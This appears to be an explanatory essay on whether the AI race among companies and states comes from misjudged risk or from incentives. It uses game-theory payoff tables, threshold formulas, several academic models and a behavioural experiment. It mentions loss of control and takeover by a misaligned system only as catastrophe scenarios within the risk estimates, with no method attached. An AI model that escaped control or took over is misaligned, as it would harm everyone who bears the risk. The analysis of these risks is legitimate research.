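# Do AI developers and states race because they misjudge the risks, or because of their incentives?

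## What are the two diagnoses, and how could they be told apart?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete for customers, researchers and investment. Governments, above all those of the United States and China, treat a lead in AI as a matter of national security. Many of the people who run these companies believe that sufficiently capable systems could cause a catastrophe, either by escaping human control or by helping someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Companies and states are building more capable systems quickly, at least partly because others are doing so, and commentators call this an AI race.

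The race is puzzling because developers continue it while warning about its risks. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, on 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a US government power to halt AI development temporarily and announced that his company would delay training a new model by at least six weeks. Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI warned that a system vastly beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. Neither company proposed to stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

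### Ignorance and incentives

According to the ignorance diagnosis, actors race because they have wrong beliefs about the risk, the prize or their rivals. According to the incentive diagnosis, they judge the risk correctly but race anyway because racing still serves them best. Nobody knows the true probability of a catastrophe, so a "wrong" belief can only mean one that doesn't fit the best available evidence. Ignorance in this sense includes both a minister who has never looked into the matter and a well-read executive who draws the wrong conclusion.

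Seeing people race does not show which diagnosis is right. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, separates what people do from what is in their interest, giving the example that chess champions can play one another fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She compares AI developers to cities that each drag a wooden horse through their own gates for fear that an enemy will get the contents first, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy agents. If the horses are dangerous enough, the cities are making a mistake even by selfish standards, which is a very pure form of the ignorance diagnosis.

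The most familiar kind of ignorance is about the danger itself. Public warnings do not rule it out, because a person can warn of a risk and still underestimate it. Amodei holds that developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that the standard of safety Anthropic aims at is "woefully inadequate". Whether Amodei underestimates the danger depends on which of them is right. An actor can also overestimate the danger, and correcting that mistake would remove a reason for caution.

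Beliefs about the prize can be wrong too. The investor and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a state only months behind might stay behind permanently. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, by contrast, suggests that AI might resemble electricity, which made Thomas Edison rich but left the balance of power unchanged and is now in every developed country. If so, a government that raced for a permanent lead would be running a large risk for a small and temporary one.

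The last kind of ignorance is about what rivals believe and intend. A company may wrongly assume that its competitors would never hold back, and so never find out otherwise. Simply not knowing what rivals are doing has a similar effect. OpenAI wrote that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies work to comparable standards.

Incentives can produce a race in two ways. One is a collective-action problem, in which all actors would prefer joint restraint but each has reason not to hold back alone. In 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing the whole field. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself.

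The other diagnosis is an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who decide. Suppose that racing brings a company's owners a gain of 10 units and carries an expected harm of 100, of which 2 fall on the owners. The owners gain 8 on balance, and everyone else loses 98. If every racing company were in this position, none would want to sign a binding agreement not to race, even if all the others would sign it too. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported an accusation of this type from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 and charged both Anthropic and OpenAI with "gambling with our lives".

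Human extinction would kill the decision-makers too, so it would not be a pure externality. But a chief executive who considers only his own life leaves out the other eight billion, and he may stand to gain a lot personally from taking the risk. A commenter on the LessWrong forum pointed out that, for an individual leader, building superintelligence quickly could make the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely. Such a leader might accept a risk of extinction that the public would refuse.

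### Three games

The tables below use game theory to show such preferences. Two racers, A and B, can each hold back or race. In each pair of numbers, A's comes first, and 4 stands for a side's best outcome and 1 for its worst.

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
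| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does: if B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back, and if B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. B reasons the same way, so both race and end with 2 instead of 3. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, illustrates this with two states deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. Building costs each state 1, and a state that builds alone can take 2 from the other, so it ends at +1 and its victim at −2. If both build, they face a standoff and each ends at −1, even though neither has misunderstood anything.

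In a stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. In a race with this structure, each side prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here joint restraint is stable, because a side that abandons it alone drops from 4 to 3. Joint racing is also stable, because a side that stops alone drops from 2 to 1. The same essay puts the *use* of nuclear weapons in this class. A state that strikes a peaceful rival suffers retaliation and ends at −2, whereas it would get 0 by not striking. If the rival is going to strike anyway, striking too yields −4 instead of −5.

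In Deadlock, a side prefers that both race rather than that both hold back.

| Deadlock | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

In Deadlock, racing is again each side's best choice whatever the other does, but both sides prefer the result to mutual restraint, so neither would gain from an agreement to stop. Deadlock can arise because the harm falls on people outside the game, whose losses the payoffs leave out, or because the two sides believe the danger is negligible.

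Writers disagree about which of these games fits AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) and Abraham, Kavner and Moon's report for the research organisation RAND, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, both use the prisoner's dilemma in their titles. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that states racing to superintelligence face a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. They reason that the assumptions that make winning so attractive, a decisive military advantage and governments that put survival first, also imply a high risk of great-power war and of losing control of the system. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* likewise finds that racers face a prisoner's dilemma if they think the risk is low and a stag hunt if they think it is high enough.

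This dispute matters for the two diagnoses because a payoff table lists what an actor expects, and the actor can be wrong. act65's *Why AGI is not like climate change* argues that the race remains a prisoner's dilemma "only as long as both players believe they can race and win". An incentive to race may therefore rest on an error, which an observer will miss if they write down the payoffs as the racers see them.

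### Common knowledge and assurance

In the stag hunt, two sides that both want to avoid a race can still start one if either is not confident enough that the other will hold back. If the ranks in the table are treated as amounts, A should hold back once it thinks B is more likely than not to do so. If being left behind is much worse, at −5 instead of 1, A has to be more than 87.5 per cent sure. The commentator Hunter Ash, whom the LessWrong essay quotes and disagrees with, gives a reason to think the real figure is high. He argues that a state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but with superintelligence building and firing are the same act, so a state that held back would have nothing to retaliate with.

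A's confidence that B will hold back depends partly on what B knows. Suppose two laboratories, A and B, each discover privately that their next model would probably escape control. Both now prefer joint restraint, but neither knows that the other has made the discovery, so each expects the other to continue and continues as well. Telling A about B's discovery is not enough, since B may still expect A to race and therefore race too. For both to hold back with confidence, the danger must be common knowledge, meaning that both know about it, know that the other knows, and so on. A public demonstration that both laboratories watch together can create common knowledge in a way that two confidential reports cannot.

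Rivals can have common knowledge of the danger and still not know what each other is doing in private. Assurance means having good reason to believe that a rival is holding back or will do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed providing some assurance by giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. He presents this as the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, has changed over time, as a step towards a shared way of tracking progress.

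Whether assurance is enough to sustain an agreement depends on the game. In a stag hunt, two sides need no penalties if each is sure the other will comply. In a prisoner's dilemma, a racer can do better by racing even if it is certain that its rival has stopped, so an agreement needs penalties or some other way of making one side's conduct depend on the other's.

### Two tests

Two counterfactual questions help separate the diagnoses. The belief test is whether an actor would slow down if someone corrected its beliefs and nothing else changed. The binding test is whether it would slow down if its beliefs stayed as they are but its rivals had to match its choice, so that either everyone slows or everyone races. The rivals' choice has to depend on the actor's because, if they had to stop regardless of what the actor did, an actor in a prisoner's dilemma would race ahead of them.

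The belief test also asks what people would do if their beliefs were correct, not just more frightening. Almost anyone would stop if they were certain that their next model would kill everyone, themselves included, but that is evidence of ignorance only if the evidence supports such certainty.

Company heads have answered something like both questions. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. In January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing, and he replied, "I think so" (quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). Such answers are easy to give, and examples with invented actors show more clearly how the tests work.

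| Invented actor | Why it races | Slows if its beliefs become correct? | Slows if rivals must match it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldgate, a company | Puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 when the evidence supports 1 in 5 | Yes | No |
| Boreal, a company | Judges everything correctly, but would lose its customers and staff if it slowed alone | No | Yes |
| Caldera, a state | Judges the danger correctly, but wrongly believes that its neighbour has a secret crash programme | Yes | Yes |
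| Dunmore, a company | Judges everything correctly, takes the profits and leaves most of the harm to others | No | No |

Aldgate would stop at once, whatever its rivals did, if it estimated the risk correctly. With its current estimate, it sees a joint slowdown as lost revenue for no benefit, so it turns the offer down. Boreal has no mistaken belief to correct and is waiting for the others. Only a change in the payoffs would help with Dunmore, such as a law that made its owners pay for the damage they cause.

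Caldera passes both tests because its error is about its rival. It slows when it learns that the neighbour is holding back and means to go on doing so, and it also slows under a treaty that makes the neighbour's intentions irrelevant. The first result depends on the neighbour actually holding back. If the neighbour had also been racing, out of fear of Caldera, correcting Caldera's beliefs alone would have changed nothing, because Caldera would have learned that its neighbour was racing. Each government would have had to learn that the other was willing to stop, and to know that the other had learned the same about it.

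An actor can also fail both tests without being as callous as Dunmore. Suppose the evidence supported a risk of 1 in 20 rather than 1 in 5, and that at this level Aldgate would slow down only if its rivals did too. Correcting its beliefs alone would leave it racing, like Boreal. If it were offered a joint slowdown but still believed the risk was 1 in 10,000, it would refuse. Aldgate would slow down only if both changes were made, so each diagnosis would be half right.

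Ordinary observation rarely separates these cases. On 5 November 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, despite Amodei's calls to slow down. Boreal would behave this way, but so would Dunmore if it cared about its reputation, and so would Aldgate if its leaders issued warnings while privately thinking the risk remote. Better evidence comes from times when only one condition changes, such as when a company gets alarming results while its competitors are still racing, or when a rival offers to match its restraint and nobody has learned anything new about the danger.

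### The argument for better understanding as a remedy

The choice of diagnosis affects what is worth trying. If Aldgate is typical, then AI systems that improve human judgement, by forecasting better, checking arguments or explaining technical evidence to people who cannot assess it themselves, could slow the very race that produces them. If Boreal or Dunmore is typical, the same systems may leave their users better informed and no slower. The hopeful case runs as follows:

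1. Frontier developers and states race as fast as they do largely because they hold wrong beliefs about the danger, the prize or their rivals.
2. AI systems can produce more accurate judgements on these matters than decision-makers now have.
3. Decision-makers will come to accept those judgements, even where they are unwelcome or come from a system that a rival or an interested company built.
4. The more accurate judgements will, on balance, favour slowing down or changing course.
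5. Actors who accept them will act on them, although their rivals' conduct and their own share of the gains and harms have not changed.
6. All this will happen early enough to affect the most dangerous stages of development.
7. Therefore, better understanding supplied by AI systems would slow or redirect the race.

Premise 1 is false if the incentive diagnosis is right, and Boreal and Dunmore are both counterexamples to premise 5. Premise 4 can be false even if the ignorance diagnosis is right, because a government that had underrated the prize or overrated the danger would learn that it had reason to hurry. A narrower version of the argument depends much less on premise 1. If the race is a stag hunt, the racers can be right about the danger and lack only assurance that their rivals will hold back too. An AI system that helped each side verify what the other was doing could then slow the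 race without changing anyone's mind about the risk.

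## How does the perceived risk change what a racer should do?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the LessWrong essay with the two nuclear examples, uses a simple model to find the level of risk at which the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

### The threshold

Two sides, A and B, each decide whether to build a superintelligent AI system. If neither does, both get 0. A side that builds first and keeps control of its system gets W, the value of winning. The other side gets L, the value of losing, which is negative because the winner takes something from the loser. With probability p, the first builder loses control, and the resulting catastrophe does damage d to each side. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. The essay assumes that the first system can defeat any later one or stop the rival from finishing its own, so only the first system matters.

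A's expected payoffs, meaning the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, are as follows.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0 | (1 − p)L − pd |
| A builds | (1 − p)W − pd | (1 − p)(W + L)/2 − pd |

If B holds back, A gets 0 by doing the same, so building is better only if the expected gain, (1 − p)W, is larger than the expected loss, pd. That is the case when

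p < W/(W + d).

If B builds, A does better by building too. B's decision alone exposes everyone to the danger, so the loss pd appears in both cells of the right-hand column. Building at least gives A a chance of W, where it would otherwise get L. So A should build regardless of what B does if the risk is below the threshold, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but should build only if B does when the risk is above it, as in a stag hunt.

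If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. Hunter Ash, the commentator who argued that a state without superintelligence could not retaliate, thought restraint would make sense only at a risk "well north of 50%". But the threshold reaches 50 per cent only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. The essay also notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and infers that cooperation is possible given their own beliefs. That follows only if they also think a catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, and neither has given a figure for how much worse it would be.

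The next table sets W at 1, L at −1 and d at 9. These figures and the other worked numbers below are illustrative calculations based on the essay's definitions, and do not appear in the essay itself.

| Perceived risk | A holds back, B builds | A builds, B holds back | Both build | Game | Confidence A needs in B's restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.40 | 0.50 | −0.45 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
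| 12% | −1.96 | −0.20 | −1.08 | Stag hunt | 81% |
| 20% | −2.60 | −1.00 | −1.80 | Stag hunt | 44% |
| 50% | −5.00 | −4.00 | −4.50 | Stag hunt | 11% |

The last column shows how confident A must be that B will hold back before holding back gives A the higher expected payoff. At a risk of 20 per cent, A loses 0.8 by holding back when B builds (−2.6 instead of −1.8), and loses 1 by building when B holds back (−1 instead of 0). The expected losses from these two mistakes are equal when the chance of B holding back is 0.8/(0.8 + 1), or 44 per cent. In general, when losing the race (L) is as bad for A as winning it (W) is good, the confidence A needs is (1 − p)W/(pd), the expected gain from winning divided by the expected loss from a catastrophe.

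A higher perceived risk still matters after the game has become a stag hunt, because better evidence of danger can make up for weak verification. Suppose that inspections leave A 70 per cent sure that B has stopped. A should build anyway if it puts the risk at 12 per cent, but hold back if it puts the risk at 20 per cent.

Which game the racers are playing also depends heavily on quantities that nobody can measure well. With these payoffs, an analyst who puts the risk at 8 per cent is describing a prisoner's dilemma, while one who puts it at 12 per cent is describing a stag hunt, even though their estimates barely differ. Both would be describing a stag hunt if they thought a catastrophe 99 times as bad as winning is good, because both estimates would then be far above the threshold.

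### When the racers disagree about the risk

Now suppose that A puts the risk at 2 per cent and B puts it at 20 per cent, and that each knows the other's view. A expects to gain 0.8 by building alone, and building is its best choice whatever B does. B would hold back if A did, but it knows that A will build. It therefore expects −1.8 if it joins the race and −2.6 if it stays out, so it joins. If the evidence supports B's figure, A's misjudgement starts the race, and B's incentives lead it to join even though it has judged the risk correctly.

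More information about the danger would not change B's choice, because B would prefer −4.5 to −5 even if it believed the risk was 50 per cent. Correcting A's belief, however, would put both sides in a stag hunt, where each would hold back if it was at least 44 per cent confident that the other would too. Information about the danger therefore does the most good when it reaches the least worried racer, who is probably also the least likely to look for it.

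A treaty could work even if A kept its estimate of 2 per cent. A expects −0.18 from an even race in which both sides build, because the chances of winning and losing cancel out and only the small danger is left. It would therefore sign an enforceable agreement that stopped both sides, although it would cheat if it could. But if A believes it is ahead and would win 80 per cent of the time, it expects +0.41 from the race and refuses the treaty, so overconfidence about winning can block an agreement as effectively as complacency about the danger.

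The racers can also agree that AI is dangerous and each believe that its own system would be safer. In an article for Time, Grace imagined a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person starts to sprint because he thinks Bob might sprint and would do it less carefully. Suppose each side thinks its own system has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's a 20 per cent chance. Each then expects +0.5 from building alone, so each builds regardless of what the other does, although each expects −1.05 from the resulting race. If both systems in fact carry a 20 per cent risk, each side has underestimated only the risk of its own. This is one way a company's leaders could sincerely warn the public about AI and still think it sensible to build it.

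### What winning and losing are worth

Aschenbrenner and Ash both stress how terrible it would be to lose. A reader of Grace's comparison of AI with Trojan horses similarly objected that if a rival builds a system that does what its makers want, everyone else is at their mercy. In the model, L measures how bad losing is, but the threshold does not depend on L, because A cannot lose to B if B holds back. The fear of losing therefore never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, as the LessWrong essay points out.

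The fear still matters, because it makes misplaced trust more harmful. If L is −5 instead of −1, the confidence A needs at a risk of 20 per cent rises from 44 to 71 per cent. Ash's argument gives A a reason to demand better inspections, but no reason to build against a rival it knows has stopped. Grace makes the related point that people use talk of a race to justify giving up on coordination, because they presume the other side is immovably committed to winning. Above the threshold, that presumption may be the only thing keeping the race going.

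If A learns that losing the race would do it no harm (L = 0), perhaps because the technology will soon spread to everyone, the confidence it needs at a risk of 20 per cent drops to 29 per cent. But at risks below about 5.3 per cent, the game becomes Deadlock, because A has a lot to gain from a race and nothing to lose except in a catastrophe.

W raises another problem, because the people who decide may not want the same things as those they decide for. In Time's example, Meta beating Microsoft matters little to most people but a great deal to researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists the hope of living much longer among the motives for not slowing down.

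Suppose that this hope is worth 9 to a chief executive, as much as they would lose in a catastrophe. They would get it whoever built the first safe system, so W rises to 10 and L to 8. Building alone is then attractive at any risk below 53 per cent, and below 50 per cent the executive prefers a race to joint restraint. They are in Deadlock at a level of risk where everyone else is well inside a stag hunt. Even with a perfectly accurate view of the danger, they would not want to join a treaty that bound their rivals. Only the people who bear the risk without sharing the prize have a reason to stop them.

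Other writers argue that racers overstate the prize. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a state race to superintelligence risks undermining liberal democracy, in addition to the dangers of war and loss of control. A democratic government that expected winning to damage its own institutions would have to value victory less. If that halved W, the threshold would fall from 10 to about 5.3 per cent.

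In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racers overestimate the prize and underestimate the danger. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system at least as capable as the best human experts at every kind of cognitive work. They doubt that building it first would let a state dominate the rest. They also list several routes to disaster, including takeover by a system with the wrong goals, misuse of an obedient system, and a war that a rival starts to prevent a state from getting AGI. These routes rest on different assumptions, so someone who finds one far-fetched has little reason to dismiss the others. For example, four independent risks of 3 per cent each would add up to a combined risk of about 11 per cent, which exceeds a threshold of 10 per cent even though each risk alone is well below it.

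### When staying out is better than joining

In the model so far, a racer always gains by joining a race that has already begun. This depends on the assumption that only the first system can cause a catastrophe. If the second builder's system is a separate danger, joining adds to the risk.

Suppose that each system has the same independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, regardless of which system comes first. With the payoffs used above, A should then hold back even if B builds, as long as p is above 11.1 per cent. If p is 20 per cent and B builds, A expects −2.6 if it stays out and −3.24 if it joins. Game theorists use the name Harmony for such a game, in which restraint is each side's best choice whatever the other does. In a reply to a reader, the LessWrong essayist concedes that the game can be Harmony across the whole upper range of risks once a loser's system is dangerous too.

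In the case where A and B disagree, this means that B, which believes the risk is 20 per cent, no longer follows A into the race, so A's misjudgement affects only A's decision. Which version is more realistic depends on how fast the first system pulls ahead. If it improves so quickly that it or its owner can shut down every competitor within weeks, the second builder adds little danger. But if several companies release comparable systems within months of each other, each release is another chance for something to go wrong.

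Grace described the same range of cases in 2022 with three games. In her "arms race", each side loses 1 by building, and a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other, so both build. In her "suicide race", anyone who builds destroys everything, so a rival's plan to build is no reason to build too. The third game falls between these, with a 50 per cent chance of doom. A lone builder expects −1, and each side wants to do whatever the other does. With these payoffs, building alone is worthwhile up to a risk of 45 per cent. That is much higher than 10 per cent because she makes the loss from doom no larger than the prize. Above 90 per cent, neither side should build, even if the other does. Grace says that she made these numbers up and that the loss from extinction is not really ten times the loss from building the technology.

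Grace argues that if AI is dangerous enough to be a bad bet for anyone who builds it, the world could avoid building it much as people avoid eating sand, which they do without a treaty because they know it would do them no good. Correct information would be nearly all the coordination required, apart from dealing with people who are irrational or have unusual values. This is the most optimistic version of the ignorance diagnosis. It requires a risk high enough to produce Harmony, because in a stag hunt racers would also need assurance that the others will hold back.

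Grace's other model lets racers choose how careful to be. Each divides its effort between capabilities and safety, and some of its safety work also helps its rival. In one of her examples, an uncontrolled system has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, the rival spends nothing on safety, and putting all its effort into safety would reduce the player's chance of winning from 50 per cent to zero. The player still does best by working only on safety, though most people would expect racing to be the better choice. Half of the player's safety work carries over to the rival, and getting the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than the lost chance of winning. The result depends heavily on the assumption that half the work carries over, and it would not hold if the rival ignored the research or the player kept it secret.

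Haste can have a similar effect. If the risk were 5 per cent with one side building alone, but 20 per cent in a race because both sides cut corners, a side whose rival was certain to build would expect −1.4 by staying out and −1.8 by joining. It would do better to stay out, even though its rival would win. An opponent of slowing down might reply that delay adds little safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the argument, without endorsing the race it supports, that researchers learn to control advanced systems mainly by studying and using them, so slower development also slows safety research.

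### When one side is ahead

Suppose A has a 90 per cent chance of winning if both build. In this model, that makes A, the leader, harder to persuade than B. The 10 per cent threshold does not change, because it concerns what A does when B is not competing. But if the risk is below 8.2 per cent, A is now in Deadlock and would reject a treaty, because it expects to win the race. At a risk of 20 per cent, A needs to be 59 per cent confident that B will hold back, whereas B needs to be only 14 per cent confident in A, because it would probably lose the race anyway.

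*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, reaches the opposite conclusion about who is tempted to race. It models two states that can each race or pause. A state that pauses stays in the contest but moves more slowly, and there is no chance of catastrophe if it wins. A state that races moves faster but accepts a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A safe victory is worth 1, and both states lose C in a catastrophe, where C can be larger than 1.

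If the other state pauses, a state should pause too once

C ≥ g(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

Here g is the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0, when losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes all. P is the state's chance of winning if both act alike, s is the chance that racing ends safely, and B measures how much speed a racer gains over a state that pauses. The factor (1 − P) makes the weaker state harder to persuade to pause, because it is likely to lose if both pause and could overtake a cautious leader by racing.

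With a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty about how to build superintelligence, the formulas imply that two equal states both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the outcome depends on trust, as in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. These thresholds are lower than in the LessWrong essay's model because a state that pauses can still win, so it gives up less by pausing. In the essay's model, a side facing a 15 per cent risk should build against a rival that has stopped unless a catastrophe is at least about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good.

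If one state is well ahead, with an 88 per cent chance of winning when both act alike, there is a range, from about 1.4 to 3.6, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. The two models disagree about the laggard because restraint works differently in each. In the LessWrong essay's model, a side that holds back can't win, so a laggard that does so gives up only a small chance of winning. In the preprint, a leader that holds back keeps developing, but more slowly, which gives the laggard an opportunity to overtake it. Pacing resembles the preprint's version of restraint, so under pacing the state or company in second place deserves more attention.

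A smaller prize makes a pause easier. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, two equal states can sustain a joint pause once the harm from a catastrophe is 0.8 times the value of a safe win, instead of 1.6 times. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is also rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. These are good evidence that more people are worried, but weak evidence of how heads of government weigh a catastrophe against geopolitical supremacy. The model treats the harm from a catastrophe, C, as objective and shared by both states, and the paper leaves unequal beliefs for future work.

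Both models treat the race as a single decision with a prize at the end, but real racers earn money along the way. According to Roussel and colleagues, the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues includes these interim returns, along with beliefs about costs and about when AGI will arrive, and can produce either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In the LessWrong essay's model, if each side that builds also earns 0.5 from selling its products, the threshold rises from 10 to 15 per cent, and below 5.6 per cent both sides are in Deadlock. Both sides would be racing partly for revenue they receive whoever wins.

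Risks can also build up over time. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND study, Root (2026) adds cumulative risks from misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology to a model of the race, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. A risk of 2 per cent a year looks tolerable against a threshold of 10 per cent, but over ten years it adds up to about 18 per cent. A racer that checks only whether the next step is safe enough could therefore cross the threshold without noticing.

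### More than two racers

An agreement among ten developers is more fragile than one between two. Suppose each developer thinks every other is 95 per cent likely to hold back, independently of the rest. Each then puts the chance that all nine others will hold back at only 63 per cent. With the payoffs used above, that is enough to make holding back the better choice at a perceived risk of 20 per cent, but not at 12 per cent. A larger group is also more likely to include someone who underestimates the danger. If each of the ten has an independent 10 per cent chance of putting the risk below the threshold, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will.

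The number of racers matters even if none of them makes a mistake. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger share into speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI when there are few of them, but above a critical number they expect it to leave them worse off and still race to build it.

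Dziuda explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". In the earlier example, at a risk of 20 per cent, being first is worth −1 and being beaten is worth −2.6. Each firm would prefer that nobody got there, but if somebody will, it wants to be first. These firms already know the risk, so telling them about it would not slow them down.

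The effect of money on the risk of catastrophe also depends on the number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of AGI. With few competitors, it can also make a catastrophe less likely, because firms spend some of the extra money on safety, but with many competitors it makes a catastrophe more likely. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a market with two or three developers and lower it in a market with many.

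Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to go more slowly, because its rivals then slow down too. This can't happen in the LessWrong essay's model, where both sides choose at the same time and neither can respond to the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that what one side does affects what the other will do. They accept that racing might be justified against an opponent that was certain to race, but for this reason they deny that anyone faces one.

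These results are all theoretical, and the Chicago result follows from assumptions about how firms trade off speed and safety. It shows that a well-informed industry could race at an expected loss to itself, but not that today's industry is doing so.

### An experiment with a known risk

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when they know the risk exactly. They analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited online, who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2.

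The winner could still lose everything in a "setback". The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The instructions gave the formula, the screen showed each player's current risk, and players had to pass a comprehension test before playing.

From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64.0 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60 per cent, and 56.4 per cent when it was 90 per cent. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90 than at 60 per cent, but they found practically no difference. The gap between the 10 per cent group and the others was about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. However, they added the 10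 per cent group later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. The effect of the maximum risk was no longer statistically significant after the analysis controlled for nationality and other personal characteristics. Players' general appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict unsafe choices either.

The lack of a difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups is hard to explain with any model in which racers respond rationally to risk. Of the four simple strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han analysed, the only stable one at 90 per cent is to start safely and then copy the rival's last move, whereas at 60 per cent always choosing unsafe development is stable too, so players should have been more cautious at 90 per cent. But 90 per cent was only the maximum risk. A player who chose unsafe development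 once in nine rounds ran a 10 per cent risk of a setback and was sure to beat a rival who always played safe, so an occasional unsafe choice was a good bet in every group.

The rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's next move. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had made an unsafe choice as after a safe one. In the type of analysis the researchers had planned, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence for the claim in the title, that falling behind makes people reckless, is weaker. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to make an unsafe choice, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Players who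 had just made an unsafe choice were, if anything, more likely to make another when they were ahead. The researchers did not plan to test either effect when they registered the study, and they caution that the figures do not establish causes.

The experiment rules out one simple version of the idea that racers misjudge the risks, namely that people take dangerous shortcuts in a race only because nobody has told them the odds. It is weak evidence of how much competition adds to risk-taking, because it had no comparison group without rivals. A setback also cost the winner only a few pounds and the others nothing, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm the losers and bystanders too.

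## Do the leading AI companies understand the risks they are taking?

Unlike the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, who could see their risk on a screen, the heads of AI companies have to estimate theirs. Several have said roughly what they think it is. In 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2024, Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Amodei said in September 2025 that he saw a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Hassabis has said only that the risk is above zero.

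These figures are hard to compare, because a very bad outcome need not mean extinction, and none of these men has published a calculation behind his view. But they have clearly not overlooked the danger. They could still be underestimating it, or they could be judging it correctly and continuing because of their rivals or what they stand to gain. The most useful evidence comes from times when caution meant giving something up.

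### Anthropic

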